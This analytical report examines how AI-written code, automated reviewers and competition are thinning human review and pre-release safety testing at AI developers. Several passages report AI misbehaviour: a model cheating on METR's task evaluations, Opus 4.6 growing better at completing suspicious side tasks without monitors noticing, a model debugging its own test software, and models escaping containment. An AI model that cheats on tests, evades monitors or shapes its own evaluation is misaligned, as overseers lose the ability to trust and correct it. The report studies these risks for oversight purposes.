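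| What human reviewers did | For every 100 changes before | For the 310 changes that replaced them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commented on the change | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many changes without comment as before.

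The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. If every change were the median length, reading one developer's monthly output at 200 lines an hour would have taken just under four hours in early 2025 and more than 13 in April 2026. A reviewer who still had four hours would have to read over three times as fast or leave most of the code unread.

Two of the histories described at the start of this report seem to overlap here. Late in the study, the company deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The extra silent approvals look more like the result of many small decisions by reviewers with growing queues. The company's target counted merged changes, so managers who watched only that number would have seen the gain in output and missed the loss of human review.

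He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, as the researchers acknowledge, and can miss security flaws or code that is hard to maintain. Even if the fault rate stays steady, there are more faults in total when the volume triples. Still, the results are what one would expect if many of the reviews that disappeared had been finding few problems.

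The records are a weak basis for generalising because they come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and unusually keen management. The developers chose when to start using AI, and the company introduced automated reviewers for everyone at about the same time. The records therefore cannot separate the effect of AI-written code on human review from the effect of having a machine reviewer to rely on.

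### Comparing AI-written and human-written changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and human participation in only 16%. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. Much of the apparent neglect of AI-written code therefore seems to come from which projects use agents. Duma and colleagues had to count silent approvals as no review, so the true figures for human review are higher.

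The comments people left in those reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on changes by humans. Someone who spends a review directing the agent may be examining its work closely or only trying to get the tests to pass.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research, whose work is closer to that of frontier AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%, but the review rate for changes without signs of AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it. Among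 accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%. A project could therefore maintain its usual standards for nearly everyone and still merge a lot of unreviewed code from a few accounts.

Reviewing an AI-written change can also take longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, such changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for their size and author. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 278,790 review conversations that did find 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

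Reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) give several reasons why AI-written code is harder to approve. They say it often looks right when it isn't, and there may be no human author who can explain a strange line. Tests and explanations need checking too if the same AI wrote them. About 27% of the reviewers who explained why approval was harder mentioned the size or number of the changes. These are opinions, but the difficulty is real, since a reviewer of human-written code can often rely on the author having understood it.

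Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) give the best comparison of later defects in agents' and humans' code changes in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They searched popular open-source projects for fixes that developers or agents merged within 30 days of a change. For most of these, an AI model judged whether the fix corrected the earlier change, and people confirmed about 90% of the fixes they checked. Of the agents' changes, 3.7% needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of the humans' changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans' (95% confidence interval: 1.10 to 2.39).

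The agents may have had different tasks, and a fault gets fixed only if someone notices it. The comparison also covers changes from the first half of 2025, so it is probably a poor guide to the error rates of current models. The more lasting lesson is that a merged change may still need work, which a company that measures productivity by merged changes can easily forget.

### Machine reviewers and the queue

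Most programmers already let AI do some of their reviewing, which is the obvious way to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% of 2,590 respondents had personally used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. The survey did not support the idea that this eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. However, the paper's interviews suggest that people often turn to AI because they already have too much to review, so simply comparing users with non-users could make a helpful tool look useless.

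Making review easier may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, pull requests from humans rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. The tool may not have caused the whole increase, because projects choose when to adopt it and may do so when they expect to be busy. But an organisation that relies on an AI reviewer to free up staff time should check whether its staff have more time for each change.

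### The case against approval boards

Some review steps should be dropped, and the best-known evidence for this comes from the software industry. Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve changes before they reach customers. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared such companies with others, using survey data that Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* dates to 2014 to 2017. Companies with outside approval released changes less often and took longer to deliver them and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as those of other companies. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

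DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports later findings from the research programme behind the book. It proposes that slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in large batches, which are riskier and harder to repair. A company that responds to each failure with another approval step can therefore make the next failure worse. DORA's 2019 survey found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

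Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reached a similar view in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), which used financial firms' own records of more than a million changes made in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of emergency changes, which skip or shorten some of the usual checks.

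The boards may still have caught some problems. Major changes are more complex, so they might have failed even more often without a board. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they know they will have to defend their work. The FCA points out that emergency changes often happen during an existing incident, so staff may not record a new one. Octopus Deploy notes that companies sometimes set up boards after a series of failures, so cause and effect could run the other way in the DORA surveys. If a board brought a high failure rate down to average, a survey would show no effect.

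The evidence is strongest against distant committees that treat all changes alike. It does not support reducing oversight in general or letting people approve their own work. DORA still recommends that someone other than the author approve each change, supported by automated tests, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found that effective change management was associated with better availability, while sending every change to a board was not.

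### Changes that a company can take back

DORA's advice depends on failures being visible and reversible. If a shopping site stops taking orders, its owner finds out within minutes and can restore the old version. Small, frequent releases make faults easier to find and undo, so preventing every fault beforehand matters less. Failures from most code changes at a frontier AI developer are probably also visible and reversible.

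Some software changes have effects that can't be fully reversed, even though they look the same in the records as changes that can. The software flag that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on its contractor platforms caused no outage, so a measure of failed changes would have counted it as a success. The company could switch the classifiers back on, but it could not undo the exchanges that had already happened. A developer can therefore learn little from surveys about outages about how to review changes to its safeguards.

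Code review records provide even less evidence about a decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download, which nobody can reverse. A company cannot make such a release safer by doing it more often in smaller pieces. Releasing a model through the company's own servers falls in between, because the company can withdraw the model but cannot recover what users have already obtained.

The DORA research is also not evidence against external testing of AI models. In that research, "external" means outside the team, and the usual example is a manager or committee that approves a change without having worked on it. Outside testers who spend weeks experimenting on a model, by contrast, produce new evidence about it. One of DORA's criticisms, that people far removed from the work can fail to understand what they are approving, may still apply to the executives who decide whether to release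 a model.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail site had several outages in early March 2026. One of two accounts of what followed comes from internal documents that journalists obtained. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises the Financial Times's report, which cites a briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the newspaper also reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI from a document before the meeting about the outages.

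Amazon disputed this in a public correction, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon described the meeting as a regular weekly one.

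The accounts conflict on the sign-off rule, but other parts are compatible. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* again relies on press reports of internal documents. It describes a temporary policy under which engineers would need additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks to change about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, calling this "controlled friction". Amazon could have tightened review of all changes to critical systems without making a rule about AI, and its correction does not mention the reset.

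The outages seem to have been expensive. Canadian Occupational Safety cites reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. Losses that large would explain why a company might slow its engineers for 90 days, whatever caused the failures. Limiting the extra checks to critical systems would also fit DORA's advice about high-risk changes, although DORA warns against responding to instability with more approvals.

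Neither account shows that Amazon's code reviews had weakened. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October, and its engineers were producing more code with AI, so reviewers plausibly had less time for each change. To find out, an investigator would need records showing who reviewed the changes behind each outage, how long they spent, and whether a careful reader could have seen the fault. For the incident that Amazon attributes to bad advice from an AI tool, it may be more useful to ask why one engineer's mistake could affect so much of the site.

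## AI developers' release testing and written safety commitments

Frontier AI developers cannot take back what people have already obtained from a model, so their review before release matters a great deal. Outsiders learn about this review from system cards, external testers, and staff who resign or talk to journalists. These sources are fairly good evidence of how long testing took and what the rules were, but poor evidence of how many faults the tests missed.

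### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI had its first big chance to apply the safety framework it adopted in December 2023 when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet the launch date. Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

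A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The party invitation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since OpenAI expected to launch something either way. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

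Critics and defenders agree that the tests took one week, so that fact is fairly certain. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and the article gives no example of a danger that the tests missed. The critics had expected the model to pass.

Other testing of GPT-4o took much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, working from early March to late June. They worked for about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it.

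In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a similar problem with a newer model, o3. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had received six months of testing and that sources blamed the change on competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the hurry "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

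Comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 is probably unfair, because it sets the length of a whole programme against the time that some individual testers may well have had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but did not say how long any of them had access. METR, the independent evaluator, worked on o3 and a smaller model for about three weeks.

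The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, staff give a model extra training to find out how dangerous it could become. Some testers had examined "checkpoints", versions still in development. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation can explain faster testing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left some tests out.

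### External testers' time since late 2024

The examples in the table come from a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The list includes only models with a published duration, so it may not be representative.

| Model | Release | External tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
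| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

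These figures do not show a steady decline in testing time. METR had three times as long to test GPT-5 as it had for GPT-4.5 six months earlier. The UK institute had less time for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, but two models are too few to establish a trend. More consistently, external testers get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Only GPT-5 comes close, since METR received its first version 20 weekdays before release. For most of these models, developers seem to have fallen short of such a standard all along rather than abandoned it.

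Information about testing time for more recent models is less complete. METR (2026) describes the access it had to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but does not give the duration. In July some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often had to share one connection with a usage cap, which limited how much they could do each day. The time companies spend on their own testing is even harder to establish. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of a model throughout its training, so there is no single start date.

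More testing time would not solve every problem. METR tried to estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. It concluded that the model was not far more capable than others, but it based this partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI, so the external review was not fully independent of the developer.

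The number of days METR had also understates its access. OpenAI gave it a version of the model without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and information about internal incidents. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

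Testers also depend on developers for future access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, though it stands by its conclusions. Such comparisons would help the public see which developer has the weakest safeguards.

### Opus 4.6 and the tests it outgrew

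Anthropic's ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a criterion can weaken even if nobody loosens it. The threshold was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic had tested for it with simpler tasks, on the reasoning that a model that fell short of them could not do the whole job. Anthropic reports these results:

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed up low-level computing code | 100 times faster | 190 times faster, or 427 with an experimental setup |
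| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Complete a set of small research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | Pass 90% of the tests | 98% of basic tests, 66% of complex ones |

Passing these tests did not prove that the model could replace a researcher. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, so Anthropic had some warning that the tests would soon stop being useful. The company is now retiring many of them.

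Anthropic then relied mainly on judgement and its survey of 16 staff, but it had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected a model past the threshold to get many "yes" answers, across most kinds of work. Setting a number beforehand would have left less room for the launch to influence how the company interpreted the answers.

Anthropic gave substantive reasons for its conclusion. Staff said the model struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work, revise its plans when it learned something new, and keep track of a large codebase. Records of internal use also showed it failing at many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found easy. But staff estimated that it had raised their productivity by a median of 100%, and Anthropic expected that a near-future model could well cross the threshold.

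Anthropic also limited the harm a wrong ruling could do. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company's policy would have required level 3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote its sabotage report to that standard anyway, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments.

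In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors, a finding that might have put Mythos 5 over the threshold under the old wording. The new wording may describe the danger better, but this change could have altered the result, unlike the lower threshold for virus protocols.

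Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. This decision suggests that Anthropic does not always put sales ahead of caution.

### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders cannot examine the reasons for a model's release until they have read its system card, though a late card does not prove that the testing was late. The best-known cases of late cards date from 2024 and 2025.

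- OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI published its card on 8 August, 87 days later. A complete card could not have come out at launch, because external testing continued until late June, but OpenAI could have published an interim one. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no card at all, explaining that this was not a frontier model.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental.
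- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. An adviser to the company had said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's and Google's explanations depend on how a company classifies a release. Skipping the card for a model weaker than one already tested may be reasonable. Calling a model "experimental" is less convincing if the public can use it, because the label does not make the model less dangerous. OpenAI made a related choice with GPT-5 when it openly decided not to repeat its safety tests on a setting that lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. It considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies", but the decision left a gap in its testing.

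Prompt publication also has a drawback, since errors may have to be corrected later. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, 3 September, and revised it on three dates that month. One revision corrected health-test scores from a misconfigured evaluation. Another added detail on the limits of the alignment tests, including that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere. A public change log at least lets readers find such corrections.

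Small edits can also affect promises. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 at first described a commitment to write sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The company had begun correcting the card by the day after launch, and by 10 February the text covered "all future frontier models". Anthropic says this matches the original commitment, so the edit probably corrected the description rather than weakened the commitment. A reader would need both versions and the earlier card to check this.

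### How the safety frameworks changed

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025. The table uses the paper's quotations and summaries, and adds Anthropic's changes in 2026.

| Date | Developer | What the new text provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate, which it might loosen only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments |
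| December 2023 | OpenAI | No clause on rivals |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | No clause on rivals |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
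| May 2025 | Anthropic | The clause on rivals stayed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | The February sentence went, but security could still be lower if similar public models had weaker security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | A new framework replaced the original commitment to pause |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | A revised threshold for novel weapons |

To lower its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what its rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share evidence of this. Anthropic's 2025 text was less specific about how far the company might lower its safeguards, but committed it to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate that risk. METR was still using OpenAI's April 2025 framework to judge GPT-5.6 Sol in June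 2026.

OpenAI's limits on release also changed form. Its scorecard for GPT-4o allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding that it met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the older one measured the risk left after safeguards and the newer one describes what the model could do with the right tools and access. Checking whether OpenAI kept to its old limits would now require judging how well the safeguards work, which is much harder than reading a score.

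The companies openly decided on every change in the table, so the claim that nobody decided does not apply to any of them. Some of the decisions may have been bad, and readers may disagree with the reasons, but the companies can be held to account for them.

### Judging safety by what rivals do

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, a company may spend time and money blocking that help without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that a company could establish it in practice.

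A company would have to find out whether the rival's model is really as capable, whether its safeguards are really weaker, and whether copying those safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Developers have difficulty measuring even their own models, as with Opus 4.6. They also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's safeguards are easy to underestimate.

In a hypothetical example, company A blocks 95% of dangerous requests and company B blocks 90%. A sees only some of B's safeguards, estimates that B blocks 80%, and cuts its own rate to 85%. A is now laxer than B but believes it is still stricter. If B then underestimates A's rate in the same way, it may cut its own to 80%. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously should make this less likely, but the framework does not explain how the company would confirm them.

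The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm:

- For deliberate misuse, risk stays the same only if criminals know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last of these is unlikely, because models can have complementary strengths.
- For accidents, such as bad medical advice, risk grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model. A second such model therefore adds to the harm.
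- For loss of control, two models that each carry an independent 1% risk have a combined risk of almost 2%, and they might also make each other more dangerous.

Williams and colleagues warn of a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one careless company sets the standard for everyone, much as race models predict. They also describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody keeps track of the total. Ten successive decisions that each raised the industry's overall risk by 5% would leave it 63% higher. No company would have chosen that combined increase, even though each made its own change openly.

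Williams and colleagues warn about what the clauses allow, but they do not describe a case in which a company invoked one to lower its safeguards.

### Do revisions follow safety findings or competition?

Barkett and colleagues proposed this question as a test but did not run it themselves. They also predict that thresholds will become more precise or stricter if companies are learning, and that the wording will become more permissive and clauses about rivals more entrenched if deviance is becoming normal.

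The clauses on rivals mostly support the second prediction. In 2023 Anthropic had a narrow emergency clause and OpenAI had none. By mid-2025 Anthropic had widened its clause and kept it through another revision, and OpenAI had added one. Google DeepMind added a broad statement and later removed it, but kept a narrower version. Anthropic said its 2026 rewrite also concerned competition, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on.

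Other changes look more like learning from experience. Anthropic added a capability threshold in March 2025 and began writing sabotage reports when its tests stopped being informative. OpenAI tightened its isolation of models after some escaped containment in July 2026. It also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and paused work that did not comply. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Most of these changes affected daily practice or a risk rating, so a comparison of the frameworks alone would miss them.

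Dates alone cannot show whether a rival's release prompted a company to revise its safety commitments, because AI companies release models so often. If rivals made an important release once a month on average, at random times, about 63% of revisions would come within a month after one by chance. A researcher would need to compare this figure with the actual rate across many revisions, but the three companies have made only a few major ones. Safety incidents are now also common enough that a revision could closely follow one by chance.

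Even a clear link with competition would not show that deviance had become normal. A company that writes a clause about its rivals knows that it may depart from its old standard, and has decided that keeping the standard is too great a disadvantage when others do not share it. This is closer to the deliberate choice in a race model than to normalisation. The proposed test can help separate learning from competitive pressure, but evidence of what people inside the company believed would be needed to tell whether a change came from normalisation or calculation.

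The small changes are better candidates for normalisation. No framework in the table sets how many days external testers get or how much doubt a company may accept in a ruling, so a company can cut testing time or accept more doubt without revising its framework. Anthropic called its case for Opus 4.6 more tenuous than any before it, and four months later called its ruling on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. It's good that Anthropic is honest about this, but if every ruling may be a little less certain than the last, the company needs to say how much doubt would make it refuse.

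### What staff testimony adds

Barkett and colleagues suggest that former employees' accounts could provide some of this evidence, and that agreement between independent accounts would support the normalisation theory. They name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders as former employees. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, according to the Sun Journal.

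These accounts deserve weight because they come from people who had seen the work from inside, including Leike, who had helped lead one of OpenAI's safety teams. But all three left OpenAI between February and May 2024, so their agreement is weak evidence about other developers or about OpenAI today. They may also have influenced one another. People who resign over safety are more likely to be worried about it than those who stay, but the silence of those who stay is little reassurance. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees were still asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public.

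Specific claims are more useful than general ones because a company can confirm or deny them. OpenAI's representative, for example, confirmed that the tests took one week. A claim that a company's culture has changed is much harder to check, and it could be true even if every important test was adequate.

Concern also comes from within OpenAI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's serving chief scientist said the acceleration of AI was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A serving chief scientist knows far more about current practice than an employee who left in 2024, and has less reason to embarrass the company. The appeal is good evidence that senior people feel competitive pressure and want help to resist it, but it does not identify any test that OpenAI shortened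 or dropped.

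## AI developers' use of AI in their own safety reviews

When deadlines are short, frontier AI developers can use their own AI tools to do some of the reviewing, an option NASA and Boeing did not have. An AI reviewer may catch faults that a hurried person would miss, as Anthropic's classifier did in the permission-prompt study. But the developer is then relying on a system much like the one under review, and sometimes on the same one.

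### Meta's instant decisions

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to rely almost entirely on people to review the risks of new features. A feature could not reach billions of users until the company's risk assessors had approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The new process worked like this:

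1. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it immediately receives an "instant decision", in which an AI-driven system identifies the risks and lists the requirements that the project must meet.
3. The team checks that it has met them, then launches.

People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask.

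Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's description. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that people write the rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and that software applies them. Anything the software flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person. Sherman did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision.

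The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If a person wrote the rule but nobody looks at the project, software still makes a decision that an assessor used to make. This is automated review, whether or not the software uses AI. It is also partly delegated review, because the product team describes its own project and confirms its own compliance. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

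The questionnaire is probably the weakest part. An assessor can ask about something the team left out, but a rule can be applied only to the answers the team gives. Boeing's staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might attract more scrutiny. A team at Meta could face less scrutiny even if it answered honestly, because it might not have recognised that a feature posed a new risk.

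Automating risk reviews has real advantages for a company that conducts many of them. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours on standard forms before a review could begin. He says the AI system now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the relevant legal requirements, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Fixing a design at that stage is usually easier than fixing it just before launch. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that companies wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks on it.

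Protti writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check it for accuracy. That sounds like more human involvement than the 2025 documents described, but Protti also says that Meta wants manual processes to be a fallback. Both statements can be true if experts check only a sample of the decisions. Meta had told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed.

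How much such an audit can reveal depends on its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software reviews 27,000 projects a year and wrongly clears 1% of them. Auditors who reread 300 decisions chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the software wrongly clears 0.1%, or 27 projects, the same audit would have about a three in four chance of finding none. Protti gives no audit results and doesn't say what share of problems the new system or the assessors catch, so Meta's claim of "dramatically better outcomes" is hard to check. If AI describes a project wrongly when it fills in the form, an automated review may also miss the error because it relies on the same description.

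Protti announced inside Meta in March 2025 that the company would automate reviews to "simplify decision-making". Allyn and Bond name growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others as one factor, though this is their analysis and not a quotation from the documents. Meta also had more laws to follow and more kinds of risk to cover. Regulation seems to have limited the change. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review products for privacy, and decisions about products and user data in the European Union stayed with its headquarters in Ireland.

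Most of these reviews concern app features, so they say little about how Meta decides whether to release a frontier model.

### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic disclosed a case much closer to the release decision in its system card for Opus 4.6. It had used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic had thus delegated part of the review to the model under review. It warned that a model with harmful goals could influence the tools meant to measure it.

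The company said the risk was small because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from tests and Opus 4.6 had worked on test software. Anthropic also drew on outside testers, reports from staff who had used the model, and methods that examine a model's internal workings. It found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing, so the case for low risk depended more on the model having no harmful goals than on Anthropic's ability to catch it acting on them.

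Ordinary mistakes are probably a more immediate problem than sabotage. If a bug marks correct answers as wrong, a model looks less capable, and so safer, than it is. A bug that makes the model look more dangerous threatens the launch, so staff have a strong reason to look for it. Suppose the test software contains ten bugs of each kind, and hurried staff find eight that make the model look dangerous but only four that make it look safe. Six of the eight remaining bugs then favour release, although nobody intended to bias the result.

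Frontier AI developers' test software sometimes has errors, as it did in Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra. Those errors may have been unrelated to AI-written code. A model that helps with debugging may also find errors that tired staff would miss, so Anthropic's tests could have been worse without its help.

Anthropic expected the problem to grow as models improve and schedules stay tight. It warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for work that affects whether the tests can be trusted. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

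This is unusually good evidence of production pressure, because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate it. It does not establish that any test result was wrong, and Anthropic did not attribute the pressure to a rival.

### Forty-five times as much code

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff would have to understand has grown sharply since 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. The code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

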